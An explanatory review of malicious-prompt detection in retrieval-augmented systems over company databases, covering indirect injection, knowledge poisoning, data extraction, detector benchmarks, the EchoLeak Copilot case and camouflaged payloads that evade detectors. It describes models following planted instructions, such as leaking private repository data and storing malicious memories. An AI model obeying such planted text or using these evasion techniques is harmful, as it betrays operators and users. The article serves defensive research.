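# Detecting malicious prompts in retrieval-augmented language-model systems with internal databases: the role of deployment context

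## How a retrieval system over an internal database works, and where malicious prompts enter

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), software searches a collection of documents for passages relevant to a question, then gives those passages and the question to a large language model, which writes an answer. Companies, hospitals and law firms use RAG to build chat interfaces to their own files. The private documents and records that such a system searches are its internal database. Because the model draws on these files, staff can correct an answer by correcting a document, without retraining the model.

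Such a system also gives people new ways to misuse a language model. A malicious prompt is text, either typed by a user or stored in the database, written to make the system act against its operator or users. Detectors are programs that try to recognise such text in time to stop it. Many are text-only, meaning they judge one piece of text with no information about the deployment. But the same words can be harmless in one system and an attack in another, so researchers have built context-aware detectors, which also consider some part of the deployment context (the query, the retrieved passages, the user's role and permissions, the contents of the database, or the purpose of the application). Researchers disagree about how much the added context helps and whether any gain holds up against unfamiliar attacks. A rival approach focuses on limiting what the system can access.

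### One request, step by step

In a hypothetical example, staff at an industrial pump manufacturer ask an assistant questions. The assistant's database holds service manuals, the travel policy, customer contracts, payroll records, and the notes that engineers and customers type into a ticket form.

*SoK* (Bodea, Meisenbacher and colleagues, 2026), a review of 72 papers on privacy in RAG, divides the process into indexing, retrieval and generation. During indexing, which happens before anyone asks a question, software cleans the files, cuts them into short passages and converts each passage into an embedding, a long list of numbers designed so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. A vector database stores these lists and makes them searchable.

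Suppose a technician submits the query q, "How long do I have to file a travel claim?" The system also converts q into an embedding, scores each stored passage by how close its embedding is to that of q, and keeps the k highest-scoring passages. *Five Queries Are Enough* (2026) writes this step as TopK(score(q, d)), where d ranges over the documents in the database. Engineers choose k. If k is 3, the search might return the paragraph of the travel policy that sets a thirty-day limit (d1), an entry from a page of common questions (d2), and a ticket note in which an engineer complains about a late reimbursement (d3). The application combines these passages with the technician's question and the system prompt p, which contains the operator's standing instructions, in this case to answer staff questions from the supplied passages. The language model f then generates the answer f(q, p, d1, …,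 dk), which here is thirty days.

The system retrieved d3 only because it resembled the query. Nobody checked whether it was true or who wrote it. The basic design also ignores who is asking, so unless engineers add permissions to the search, it covers payroll records as well as the travel policy. The system then adds the retrieved passages to the prompt automatically, and Palanisamy, Chalapathi and colleagues (2026) warn in *Security and Privacy in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* that the model may treat them as trusted. The model may therefore follow an instruction that appears in a ticket note.

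### Who attacks, and what they want

An attacker can write the query q, or write a document that the system later retrieves as one of the passages. Yao, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *ControlNet*, call the first attacker the adversarial client and the second the adversarial collector. At the pump maker, the client might be a contractor with an ordinary login, and the collector might be a customer who fills in the ticket form.

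A customer can put malicious instructions into the database without breaking in. NVIDIA's developer guide, *Mitigating Stored Prompt Injection Attacks Against LLM Applications*, describes an attacker who enters instructions instead of a title in a free-text field for favourite books. The application later gives those instructions to the model as if they were evidence. An attacker can also leave text on wikis or in code repositories for other people's software to collect.

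In direct prompt injection, the contractor writes instructions into the query itself, for example to override the system prompt. In indirect prompt injection, the instructions are in content that the system retrieves, and the user is not the attacker. NVIDIA observes that a direct injection mostly affects the person who typed it, whereas planted text can change the answers that many users receive. This is a fair description of a chatbot with no access to private data, but when the system searches an internal database, a typed query can also harm other people because the contractor may obtain their records.

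The customer can plant either a command or a false statement. Suppose the ticket note contains a command to end every answer about spare parts with a link to a site of the customer's choosing. The note then hijacks the technician's conversation, because the reply serves a task that the technician never set. If the note instead states a wrong pressure limit for a valve, in the tone of a manual, this is knowledge poisoning, which means planting false passages in the database so that the system gives an answer the attacker chose. *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this category with PoisonedRAG, which injects passages to alter the answers to queries known in advance. A detector can look for the command in the first note, but the second contains only a false claim, which may be worded normally.

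Usage in the literature is looser than this. Xu and colleagues sort attacks by the point at which the attacker first acts, so they count a planted document as poisoning even when its payload is an instruction. The formal definition in *RAG Security and Privacy* (Arzanipour, Behnia and colleagues, 2025) is broad in another way, because it counts an attack as successful if at least one of the crafted documents added to the database is retrieved for the chosen query. To mislead anyone, the false pressure limit must also prevail over whatever the genuine manual says in the same prompt.

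The contractor wants private data, and the most direct way to get it is an extraction attack, a query or series of queries meant to make the system reproduce its database. Arzanipour and colleagues describe the typical query as having two parts. One names a topic, which steers the search towards the wanted documents, and the other tells the model to repeat what it has been given. They measure success by how closely the answer resembles a stored document. The command to repeat is the conspicuous part, but an attacker can do without it. Xu and colleagues list one method that extracts the database's knowledge without an explicit jailbreak (wording that gets a model to ignore its safety rules), and another that works through a collection by following the relations between its documents.

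In membership inference, the attacker already has a particular document in mind, or a good guess at it, and wants to find out from the system's answers only whether it is in the database. For the pump maker, that might be a settlement with a named former employee, where the document's existence is itself the secret. Arzanipour and colleagues define the attack as a game. A challenger tosses a coin to decide whether to pick a document from inside or outside the database. The attacker submits a query, receives the answer and guesses whether the document was in the database. Blind guessing is right half the time, and a system protects membership if no attacker can do more than negligibly better. The attacker doesn't need much access. The weakest of the three attackers considered in *DCMI* (2025) has only the text of the replies, without the model's internal probabilities or any knowledge of the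 database. According to Palanisamy and colleagues, systems that also display citations or similarity scores reveal more.

### Where a detector can sit

An operator can place a detector at any of four points along the path of a request, and the choice determines which parts of the deployment context the detector can use.

| Position | Text under judgement | Context available | Context missing |
|---|---|---|---|
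| At ingestion | A new or changed document | Its author and source; the rest of the database; the application's purpose | Every future query; the role of whoever asks |
| On the query | q | The user's role and permissions; the user's earlier queries; the application's purpose | The passages that the search will return |
| After retrieval | d1, …, dk | q; the other passages and their sources; the user's role and permissions; the application's purpose | The answer |
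| On the output | f(q, p, d1, …, dk) | All of the above | Later queries in the same series |

Checks at ingestion run once per document, so they can be slow. NVIDIA recommends limiting the length and format of entries where the application allows it, and having a person review documents with outlying embeddings. A wrong pressure limit can pass all of these checks, which run before anyone knows what question will retrieve it. Among the studies that Xu and colleagues collected, 42 of 64 attacks begin by planting content before retrieval, but only 4 of 56 defences act mainly at that stage. These counts of papers are weak evidence of how often real companies are attacked this way, but they do show a gap in research on defences at this stage.

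A detector that checks the query receives the contractor's words and could also be given the contractor's role. It needs both, because a request for the night shift's home addresses is routine from a payroll clerk but alarming from a contractor. The same detector can't catch a malicious prompt in the customer's ticket note, because it checks only the technician's query, which is a harmless question about spare parts.

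After retrieval, the question and the passages are available together for the first time. Rai (2026), in *Context-Aware Prompt Injection Detection via Small Language Models in RAG Pipelines*, puts a small language model at this point, between the retriever and the generator, to check whether instructions in the passages fit what the user asked for. A detector placed here can also examine the passages as a set. This is useful because Palanisamy and colleagues describe attacks on the step in which software selects, orders and trims passages to fit the model's limited input. In these attacks, each document looks benign and relevant by itself, but several together crowd out the genuine evidence. The check delays every response because it runs while the user waits.

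A detector on the output can check the answer for long stretches copied from the retrieved passages, or check it against the user's permissions. This is the last chance to stop a leak, and it may be early enough for a system that only produces text. Output checks are less effective against membership inference, because an innocuous answer can reveal that a document exists. Blocking or editing a reply also doesn't remove stored copies of it, and Bodea and colleagues point out that answers kept in logs, caches and conversation histories can resurface for other users.

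The table lists what a detector could use at each point, but existing safeguards often use less. Bodea and colleagues, whose search for papers ended in July 2025, found that researchers acknowledge that it matters who is asking and what that person is allowed to know, but offer few protections that take this into account. They found the same imbalance in work on the stored data, where far more research addresses removing personal details from documents than keeping documents from insiders who have no right to them.

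How to test a detector fairly also depends on where it sits in the system. For indirect injection, *Confidently Wrong* (2026) argues that the test should score an instruction inside a host document. Scoring the instruction without its document does not measure the detection of indirect injection.

### Measuring a detector when attacks are rare

Detectors commonly return a score, and a threshold determines how the system handles the input. In *Confidently Wrong*, the score is an estimated probability of attack, which the rest of the system can use to block, flag or trust an input. When a real attack gets a very low score, the system treats the score as evidence that the input is safe and lets the attack through.

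At a given threshold, a detector's recall is the share of attacks it flags, and its false-positive rate is the share of harmless inputs it flags. *BASIS* (2026) computes the ordinary false-positive rate on clean inputs and keeps a separate figure for inputs containing an injection that fails to breach the model. Flagging a failed injection is a mistake if the aim is to stop breaches rather than to find injections.

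Lowering the threshold never lowers recall or the false-positive rate, so a detector can raise recall by accepting more false alarms. Researchers summarise this trade-off by plotting recall against the false-positive rate at every threshold and taking the area under the curve, known as AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). AUROC equals the probability that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless input, with ties counting half. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

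How common attacks are doesn't affect any of these measures, but it strongly affects the workload of whoever reads the alarms. Suppose the pump maker's assistant receives 10,000 requests in a month, of which 10 are attacks, and its detector has 99% recall and a 3% false-positive rate. The detector will flag about 10 attacks and about 300 of the 9,990 harmless requests, so someone who opens every alarm will find about one attack in 31. If the system blocks whatever the detector flags, about 300 harmless questions from employees will go unanswered.

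Such rates are realistic. Rai reports a recall of 0.994 and a false-positive rate of 0.026 on a test set in which nearly half the records were attacks. The set had 342 harmless records, so the detector raised about nine false alarms and looks nearly flawless. The pump maker's case differs only in its mix of harmless and malicious inputs.

The share of alarms that are genuine is called precision. With π for the share of inputs that are attacks, R for recall and F for the false-positive rate,

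precision = πR / (πR + (1 − π)F).

When π is small, the share of alarms that are genuine depends mainly on how F compares with π. If one request in a thousand is an attack, the pump maker would need a false-positive rate of about 0.1%, a thirtieth of its current rate, for half its alarms to be genuine. Raising recall from 99% to 100% would barely change that share.

In *PIDS-Bench* (2026), the projected precision of the two fine-tuned detectors follows the same curve, falling as injections become rarer. The better detector, built on the language model DeBERTa, would have a precision of 0.893 when one input in ten is an injection, 0.431 at one in a hundred and 0.070 at one in a thousand. By the formula, these figures imply a false-positive rate below 1.4%, which most readers would call low.

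A detector with a good AUROC can still produce mostly false alerts. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) examines detectors for agents, which are language models that act through software tools. One detector has an AUROC of 0.879, but with its threshold set for 80% recall and attacks at 2% of cases, it produces 12.2 false alerts for every true one. The same detector flags 11.8% of benign runs but 38.7% of "hard negatives", harmless cases that are difficult to tell from attacks. This difference matters for the pump maker because its service manuals consist largely of instructions, and a false-positive rate measured on ordinary prose may well understate the rate for them. Rai raises a similar doubt about financial, medical and legal documents.

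Screening passages one at a time raises the rate of false alarms per request. If a request brings back five harmless passages, and the detector wrongly flags each with a probability of 3%, independently of the others, 14% of harmless requests will set off at least one false alarm. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026) captures this effect for one of its sets of clean tool outputs by reporting the share of tasks with at least one flagged output. It also gives each detector's recall at a false-positive rate of 1%, because a deployed detector handles far more harmless text than injected text. Even this measure favours the detectors, because the evaluation picks the threshold on the same harmless examples it uses for scoring. An operator has to set the threshold before the requests come in.

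## The case for judging the text alone

The pump maker could download a text-only detector, run it on its own servers, and put the same copy in front of the staff assistant, the customer chatbot and the ticket form. The detector needs no access to payroll or contracts, so it adds no new place where those records could leak, and nobody has to rebuild it when permissions or documents change.

Judging the text alone also takes little computation. Matching a list of patterns against a ticket note takes a fraction of a millisecond, and a classifier with a few hundred million parameters typically takes milliseconds on a graphics processor. *Passing the Test You Trained On* used general-purpose language models with seven or eight billion parameters as judges, and an operator would have to run one on every passage.

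The best argument for judging the text alone is that many attacks are recognizable from their wording. Text meant to divert a model from its task usually has to tell the model to do something else, and people asking about travel claims seldom write that way. *Passing the Test You Trained On* includes a test on AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office, banking and travel tasks with instructions planted in the data. Prompt Guard 2, a small detector from Meta, caught 69.4% of the planted text at a false-positive rate of 1% without access to the user's request. Two language-model judges that received the request caught 57.4% and 55.3%.

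Text-only detectors can also work on unfamiliar documents. *Defusing Explosive Prompts* (2026) trained a detector, DeFuse, on one company's emails with trigger-based injections planted in them. On other collections, including Wikipedia and Hillary Clinton's emails, its AUROC never fell below 0.9996. However, all the attacks belonged to a single family, so the result is stronger evidence of generalization to new documents than to new attacks.

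### How the main kinds work

The simplest detectors that judge text alone use pattern rules. The baseline in *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) consists of 26 detectors built from regular expressions, which are templates for strings of characters. *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (Akinrele and Gowda, 2026) publishes a rule set with its weights. The program converts the text to lower case, strips invisible characters and adds up points: 3.6 for wording that cancels earlier instructions, 3.1 for text that imitates a system message, and 2.8 for signs of encoding or filter evasion. It adds further points for some combinations. For example, a prompt that tells the model to ignore its instructions and reveal a secret in encoded form scores 3.6 + 2.8 + 2.0 = 8.4, where the 2.0 is for the combination.

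A rule-based detector shows a security officer exactly which rules fired, more directly than any other kind of detector does. But a service bulletin telling mechanics to disregard the previous instructions for a valve could trigger the rule with the most weight. The override rules cover only English and German, so the same command in French would probably go undetected.

A classifier can instead learn from labelled examples which words matter. TF-IDF (term frequency-inverse document frequency) turns each text into a list of word weights, with higher weights for words that are frequent in that text and rare in others. A simple statistical model then learns how strongly each word indicates an attack.

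Embedding classifiers replace the word weights with an embedding like the retriever's, which places a paraphrase near the original. Ayub and Majumdar (2024), in *Embedding-based classifiers can detect prompt injection attacks*, assembled 467,057 distinct prompts, about 24% of them malicious, and trained three standard classifiers on embeddings from three models. Their best combination reached an AUROC of 0.764. Its reported recall of 0.867 is presumably an average over harmless and malicious prompts. If it were the share of attacks caught, then with the reported precision of 0.867 it would imply an AUROC of at least 0.83, higher than the one they report. A two-dimensional plot of the embeddings showed no clean boundary between the two groups.

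Training an embedding classifier changes only the last step and leaves the embedding model as it is. Fine-tuning a small encoder also adjusts the network itself, using labelled attacks and harmless texts, so its internal representation can adapt to the task. The security company ProtectAI released such a detector, built on DeBERTa, in 2023 and a second version in 2024. Meta's Prompt-Guard-86M, from 2024, gave separate probabilities for injections and jailbreaks. Its successor, Prompt Guard 2, came out in 2025 in two sizes, labelled 86M and 22M. PIGuard (2025) was trained to rely less on trigger words such as "ignore" in order to reduce false alarms. Its developers also compiled NotInject, a set of 339 harmless prompts that contain such words.

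These encoders have a short input window. In *Passing the Test You Trained On*, ProtectAI's detectors and PIGuard processed only the first 512 tokens (words or pieces of words) of each input, so an instruction near the end of a long ticket would not have reached them. According to Prompt Guard's documentation, users should split a long input into segments, and the evaluation took the highest segment score.

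Llama Guard, also from Meta, is a language model trained to classify a user's message or a chatbot's reply against a list of harm categories. It works as a separate filter around the main model. The 2024 version used in the tests below has eight billion parameters, many more than the encoders have.

### Harmful content and injection

A harmful-content classifier checks whether a text asks for, or contains, something that a policy forbids, such as instructions for making a weapon. An injection detector checks whether a text tries to change what the model is doing. If a technician asks the assistant how to make explosives, the request is harmful but doesn't try to override anything. The customer's ticket note with a command to add a link to every answer is an injection, but it may not fit any harm category.

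Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, ran both types of guard on the same broad collection of attacks. Llama Guard 3 flagged 97.4% of harmful requests but only 27.4% of indirect injections. The second version of ProtectAI's guard flagged none of the harmful requests and 8.0% of the indirect injections, but it caught every attempt to persuade a model to reveal a password in its system prompt, while Llama Guard caught 15.2%. These attempts target the system prompt, so they are not extraction attacks on a database. Llama Guard is therefore good at detecting harmful requests but poorly suited to protecting a ticket system.

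The distinction also affects how to read benchmarks. Akinrele and Gowda put harmful requests and injections under one label, "adversarial", and one of their test sets contains only harmful and ordinary requests. An injection detector that scores badly on that set may still detect injections well.

### What happens on unfamiliar data

Fomin collected 18 datasets with about 105,000 samples and trained probes, which are simple classifiers, on the activations inside the language model Llama-3.1-8B as it processed each sample. Probes are not text-only detectors, because they need access to the model's internals. When the test samples came from the same datasets as the training samples, the AUROC was 0.996. Fomin then held out one whole dataset at a time, trained on the others, and tested on the one held out. The AUROC fell to 0.912, and across four language models the drop ranged from 8.0 to 16.5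 percentage points.

Accuracy on one public collection of prompts fell from 94.5% to 69.1% when that collection was left out of the training data, while accuracy on another fell by only 1.2 points. An operator could not have predicted from the overall score which result would apply to its own documents.

One likely reason is that many of the datasets are entirely malicious or entirely harmless, so a probe can label a sample correctly by recognizing which dataset it came from. For example, it can score well by treating anything that looks like a corporate email as safe, which would be dangerous in a system that retrieves corporate emails. Fomin found that the datasets were easy to tell apart, with another classifier correctly identifying a sample's source 96.6% of the time.

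To look for such shortcuts, Fomin used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal state into many features, each ideally standing for one concept. If w_j is the weight that the probe gives feature j, and w_j^(−i) is its weight when dataset i is missing from training, the feature's retention is

r_j = min over i of w_j^(−i) / w_j.

A feature counts as a dataset shortcut if its retention is below 0.5, meaning that it loses more than half its weight, or changes sign, when some dataset is left out. Of the 50 features with the largest weights for Llama, 14 were shortcuts, which is the paper's 28%. For Gemma-3-27B, the figure was 44%. These percentages depend heavily on the cut-off. With Llama, a cut-off of 0.3 gives 14% and 0.7 gives 56%. Removing the 14 features also left performance almost unchanged, because other features compensated. Fomin therefore doesn't claim that the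 shortcuts cause the drop, and the 28% is weaker evidence against text-only detectors than it first appears.

The workshop abstract of *When Benchmarks Lie* reports that three guards detected between 7% and 37% of indirect attacks on agents. The lowest rate came from Llama-3.1-8B acting as a judge, and it depends on the wording of the judge's instructions. In a related test, Fomin raised the judge's detection rate from 11% to 93% by changing those instructions, but the 93% version also flagged 91.1% of the harmless emails in one dataset. Llama Guard, which was designed for other purposes, caught 27.4% of attacks.

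Prompt Guard 2 had the highest detection rate, catching 37.3% of indirect injections while flagging only 0.4% of harmless inputs. At the same false-positive rate, Fomin's probe caught 20.5%, so access to the model's internals gave no advantage in this test. The comparison is not entirely fair to the probe, which was not exposed to the test dataset beforehand, while nobody outside Meta can check what Prompt Guard 2 was trained on. Still, missing nearly two-thirds of indirect injections is a poor result for a system in which customers write some of the documents.

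Akinrele and Gowda compared detector families directly. They call their evaluation "deployment-aware", meaning that it measures recall at fixed false-positive rates. The detectors receive no information about the deployment. They trained each family on 694 prompts from three public datasets, repeated this with three different samples, and tested the trained detectors on held-out prompts from the same datasets and on three datasets not used in training. They also tested ProtectAI's second version as released. The table gives the average percentage of attacks caught at a false-positive rate of 5%.

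| Detector | Same sources as training | Harmful requests and ordinary ones | Injections and harmless prompts with trigger words | Standard injection benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TF-IDF | 62 | 28 | 54 | 15 |
| Embeddings | 71 | 41 | 10 | 24 |
| RoBERTa, fine-tuned | 96 | 58 | 35 | 31 |
| DeBERTa, fine-tuned | 94 | 52 | 60 | 29 |
| RoBERTa plus pattern rules | 96 | 59 | 44 | 31 |
| ProtectAI, second version | 27 | 21 | 0.3 | 33 |

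The fine-tuned encoders do very well on familiar data but miss about two-thirds of the attacks on the standard benchmark. No detector leads in every column. ProtectAI's detector is the best on the standard benchmark but almost useless on the set that pairs injections with NotInject's harmless prompts, because it scores so many of those prompts higher than real attacks. Plain word weighting does surprisingly well on that set, which Akinrele and Gowda attribute to telltale vocabulary in its attacks.

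Adding hand-written indicators for suspicious phrases to the TF-IDF classifier reduced its recall on this set from 54% to 5%. The indicators matched the wording that the harmless prompts share with attacks.

DeBERTa's 60% average is also unstable. Its standard deviation over the three training samples is 37 percentage points, so a developer who trained the model once could have ended up with a good detector or a very bad one.

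### Can better training data and local thresholds repair this?

Defenders of text-only detection can reply that these failures come from narrow training data and badly chosen thresholds, and that an operator can fix both without giving the detector any context.

Thresholds do matter, since Fomin found that the best one for the probe ranged from 0.01 on some datasets to 0.73 on another. Using the default of 0.5 instead lowered F1, a score that combines precision and recall, by 17 points on BIPIA, a benchmark with instructions planted in emails, tables and code. But finding the best thresholds required labelled attacks from each dataset. The pump maker has plenty of harmless tickets for measuring false alarms, and probably very few real attacks.

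Even an ideal threshold would leave most of the problem in place. The figures in the table above already assume an ideal threshold, since Akinrele and Gowda read each detector's recall off its full trade-off curve on each test set. The researchers suggest that poor calibration, meaning scores that don't match real probabilities, explains much of the low recall at low false-positive rates, and they propose rescaling the scores. Rescaling can help an operator hit a chosen false-positive rate on new data, but it can't raise recall at that rate because it leaves the order of the inputs unchanged. Raising recall would require the detector to rank more attacks above harmless prompts.

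*PIDS-Bench* supports the same conclusion. No detector trained for the benchmark combined an F1 of at least 0.95 with a false-positive rate of 10% or less on difficult harmless prompts from public sources, at any threshold across five training runs for each fine-tuned model. Extra training on harmless prompts that resemble attacks nearly eliminated false alarms on prompts written for the benchmark, but not on prompts from other sources.

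The claim about training data has better support, although little of it comes from the two main studies. Akinrele and Gowda trained on only 694 prompts, so their results can't show what a much larger collection would achieve. Fomin did train each probe on a wide collection, all the datasets but one, and the gap remained. Seven standard methods for making classifiers generalise changed average accuracy by between −1.75 and +0.7 points. Fomin also removed every dataset of the same attack type from training, instead of only the one under test. For indirect injection, accuracy fell only from 62.3% to 61.6%, so the other datasets of that type had contributed almost nothing. These results come from simple probes, and a fine-tuned encoder might make better use of the same data.

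Newer detectors suggest that it can. The table shows results from *Passing the Test You Trained On*, in percent. The false-positive rate is for harmless AgentDojo outputs at the default threshold. The other columns give recall on each benchmark, with the threshold set for a 1% false-positive rate on that benchmark. τ-bench simulates customer service for a shop and an airline. In this evaluation, its product names contained planted instructions.

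| Detector | False-positive rate | Recall, AgentDojo | Recall, τ-bench | Recall, BIPIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtectAI, second version (2024) | 30.1 | 0.5 | 10.1 | 0.7 |
| Prompt Guard 1 (2024) | 31.9 | 9.5 | 2.9 | 36.0 |
| PIGuard (2025) | 29.5 | 2.1 | 52.7 | 95.1 |
| Prompt Guard 2, 86M (2025) | 0.6 | 69.4 | 57.9 | 10.4 |
| Horizon-Labs (2026) | 0.0 | 82.2 | 100.0 | 37.7 |

The 2024 models are outdated evidence against text-only detection. The second version of Meta's detector does far better than the first on both agent benchmarks, though worse on BIPIA. Horizon-Labs' detector leads both agent benchmarks with almost no false alarms. Its developers trained it on injections planted in documents and tool responses, and an audit of the training sources found no verbatim overlap with the attacks in any of the three benchmarks.

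The audit also shows that "wider" training data has to include attacks in more kinds of text. PIGuard's training set contains 1,116 full inputs from BIPIA, which accounts for its 95.1% score on that benchmark. It also contains 53 of the 62 attack instructions that the evaluation planted in τ-bench, but only as short, separate prompts. PIGuard caught 52.1% of the outputs carrying an attack it had trained on and 55.8% of those carrying a new one, so training on an attack did not help when the surrounding text was unfamiliar. A larger list of known attacks would therefore help the pump maker less than training examples with attacks planted in text that resembles its own tickets and manuals.

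Such training would still leave gaps. Some of BIPIA's planted instructions are for tasks unrelated to the user's request. PIGuard, which was trained on BIPIA's format, caught 93% of these. Prompt Guard 1 was next best with 39%, and every other detector or judge caught at most 20%. All of these attacks are fixed strings from public benchmarks. An attacker who knew the detector could adapt to it, so *Passing the Test You Trained On* treats its detection rates as upper bounds. Training on planted instructions is also unlikely to help against knowledge poisoning.

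## Stored documents that text-only detectors pass

Company files contain many instructions. The pump maker's manuals tell mechanics to close a valve before removing a cover, and its travel policy tells staff where to send receipts. These sentences address people, but the language model receives them in the same prompt as the operator's instructions. Microsoft (2025) describes the resulting risk that the model will misinterpret crafted data as instructions. The model can misinterpret a sentence this way even if the sentence doesn't mention an AI system.

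Text-only detectors rely heavily on wording that would be odd in a business document, and a customer who plants a malicious note in a ticket can avoid such wording. The customer can ask "whoever answers this" to include a certain link, as an honest customer might, or make no request and present the desired answer as an engineer's considered opinion. An honest person could have written either note, so a detector that flags the planted note will also flag an honest one with the same wording.

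The search step is also more likely to retrieve notes of this kind. *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier* (Chang, Bao and colleagues, 2026) found that ordinary queries almost never retrieve planted text that isn't adapted to them, so an attacker already has a reason to write about the subjects users ask about.

### An email addressed to its reader

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers an employee's questions using their mailbox, files and chats. Only people inside the organisation can query it, but anyone can send email to the mailbox. Aim Labs, a security research group, found a flaw, known as EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711), through which a single email could make Copilot leak private data without the employee clicking on anything. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*, the group contacted Microsoft in January 2025, Microsoft finished the patch in May, and Aim Labs published its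 findings on 11 June.

*Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Ravia, 2025) gives the discoverers' account of the attack. Microsoft had classifiers meant to block injections before they reached the model. The email got past them because its instructions read as if they were meant for the recipient, and because it never mentioned AI, assistants or Copilot. It also covered several ordinary workplace subjects, so a later question was more likely to retrieve it. Copilot then collected sensitive information from the rest of its input, and the researchers extracted this information through separate weaknesses in how the product handled links and images.

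Ravia calls such an email inherently difficult, though not impossible, to detect. The email contained a request for the most sensitive information available outside the email itself, which Ravia considers the main warning sign of the attack. A text-only detector trained on requests like that might have caught it. EchoLeak therefore shows that one deployed classifier failed, but not that every text-only detector must fail. Aim Labs also had a commercial interest, since the article promotes the company's own guardrails against this type of attack.

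Microsoft's public account is much shorter. The record it supplied to GCVE's *CVE-2025-32711* classifies the flaw as injection. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), an entry in the database of Spain's national cybersecurity institute, rates the severity at 9.3 out of 10. Its one-sentence description confirms that an unauthorised attacker could disclose information over a network, but doesn't mention the classifier. The claim that the email evaded the classifier comes from Aim Labs, and Reddy and Gujral give the same account in *EchoLeak*, an academic case study. Ravia writes that Microsoft confirmed no customers were affected, so the attack is known only as a demonstration against a real product. Microsoft Learn guidance tells organisations to assume that indirect injection will happen and to design systems that contain it.

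### Attacks that stay on topic and leave the task intact

When a technician asks about spare parts, a planted command to write a poem about tigers is easy to recognise as an attack. In *The Devil is in the Context*, Chang, Nikolić and colleagues (2026) separate such crude injections from subtler ones using a taxonomy of nine properties, each with two categories. They classify the planted instruction together with the user's task and the system that processes it, because the same sentence can fall into different categories in different settings. In their example, a document tells the reader to send the completed report to an address. That sentence is a legitimate command if the user asks the assistant to carry out the document's instructions, but content to be summarised if the user wants a summary.

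| Property | The two categories | Information needed besides the planted text |
|---|---|---|
| Source label | Untrusted or trusted source | The system's trust policy |
| Fragmentation | One payload or several | None |
| Visibility | Visible to the user or hidden | Whether the carrier can hide text |
| Interpretability | Readable as it stands or in need of decoding | None |
| Conditionality | Unconditional or dependent on a condition | None |
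| Agent state | No lasting change, or a change to stored memory or settings | What the system retains |
| Topic relation | Off-topic or on-topic | The user's task |
| Intended effect | Changes the actions taken, or only their content | The user's task and the available actions |
| Original task | Disrupted or preserved | The user's task |

An on-topic attack makes an unauthorised change to the information or actions in the user's task. If a technician asks for a valve's pressure limit, a passage that makes the assistant report a higher limit is on-topic, while one that makes it show an advertisement instead is off-topic. A task-preserving attack lets the assistant finish the job correctly but adds something the user did not authorise. For instance, the assistant might send a service report to the supervisor, as requested, and also send a copy to the attacker. Because the user gets the expected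 result, they have little reason to look further.

A text-only detector has no access to the user's task, so it can't determine the last three properties in the table. For example, it can detect that a passage mentions sending reports, but not whether the user asked for a report to be sent.

Chang and colleagues classify one real case as both on-topic and task-preserving. An attacker posted an issue in a public GitHub repository, worded like an ordinary bug report. When a user asked an assistant to deal with the issue, the assistant also copied information from the user's private repositories into a public pull request. A 2026 attack on Copilot was task-preserving but off-topic. The attacker's text was planted in a document about Albert Einstein, and Copilot completed the requested summary before asking whether it had been helpful. Either answer caused Copilot to store a malicious instruction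 in its memory, and that instruction affected later conversations.

A passage can stay on topic and still have suspicious wording. A note about pressure limits, for example, can begin with an order to ignore all previous instructions, which a pattern rule would catch. None of the nine properties covers whether a passage addresses a machine or a person, although the EchoLeak email got past Microsoft's classifier because it addressed a person.

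The taxonomy's developers also tested whether subtler attacks succeed against a recent model. They took 40 cases from AgentDojo's office suite and had a language model rewrite each attack so that it was on-topic, took effect only under a stated condition, and changed the content of an action without adding new actions. GPT-5.6-Luna, with no added defence, followed none of the original attacks and 7 of the 40 rewritten ones. The researchers chose this model partly because it resisted all the originals, so the zero was expected. Because they changed three properties at once, the effect of staying on topic is unknown. Still, the result shows that a model's perfect score on a familiar benchmark may reflect the kind of attack the benchmark contains.

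### How much recall camouflage costs

Pai (2026), in *Blind Spots in the Guard*, measured how a detector performs when planted text is written in the language of its host document. The test has 45 tasks, 15 each in finance, law and general questions. Each task has a clean document of 200 to 400 words and a specific wrong output that an attacker would want.

For every task, Pai prepared two kinds of attack with the same goal. The static payloads came from a bank of 20 templates that override instructions, claim authority, assign the model a new role or apply social pressure. For the camouflaged payloads, a language model read the task and its document and wrote a passage with the same vocabulary, sentence structure and tone, with instructions to avoid phrases such as "ignore previous instructions". In a financial example, the static payload is an instruction to recommend selling a stock. The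 camouflaged payload describes rising expenses and shrinking margins, then concludes that a recommendation to sell is appropriate.

The detector was a general-purpose language model, Llama 3.1 8B or Gemini 2.0 Flash, with a prompt that contained three examples of static injections and two clean documents. It returned a verdict, a confidence level and a one-sentence reason. Pai defines the camouflage detection gap as

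gap = recall on static payloads − recall on camouflaged payloads.

All figures in the table are percentages or, for the gaps, percentage points.

| | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemini 2.0 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Recall, static payloads | 93.8 | 100 |
| Recall, camouflaged payloads | 9.7 | 55.6 |
| Gap in finance | 74.1 | 28.9 |
| Gap in law | 93.3 | 53.3 |
| Gap in general questions | 86.7 | 40.0 |
| Static attacks that the model followed | 18.9 | 55.4 |
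| Camouflaged attacks that the model followed | 11.8 | 65.9 |

Pai found no case in which a detector caught the camouflaged payload and missed its static counterpart. The gap in detection between the two was widest in law, where Pai suggests that formulaic clauses help hide the payload. Service manuals are also formulaic, so camouflaged payloads may be hard to detect in the pump maker's manuals too, although nobody tested manuals.

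An attack that escapes detection can still fail, as the bottom two rows of the table show. Llama followed camouflaged payloads less often than static ones. Gemini was a better detector than Llama, but as an assistant it followed about two-thirds of the camouflaged payloads. An operator can't assume that a model that recognises an attack when asked will resist it while doing another task.

Llama labelled 118 of its 122 missed payloads clean with high confidence, and Gemini did so for 58 of its 60, so sending low-confidence cases to a human reviewer would have recovered very few of them. Llama was also highly confident in every camouflaged case it caught, so its stated confidence was little help in distinguishing catches from misses. A classifier that returns a numerical score might rank the camouflaged passages better, but Pai did not test one.

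Pai ran Llama Guard 3, a harmful-content classifier, which flagged 11.1% of static payloads and none of the camouflaged ones. This is weak evidence about injection detectors, since a recommendation to sell a stock fits no category of harmful content. Pai also used substitute payloads for this comparison because the original texts had not been saved.

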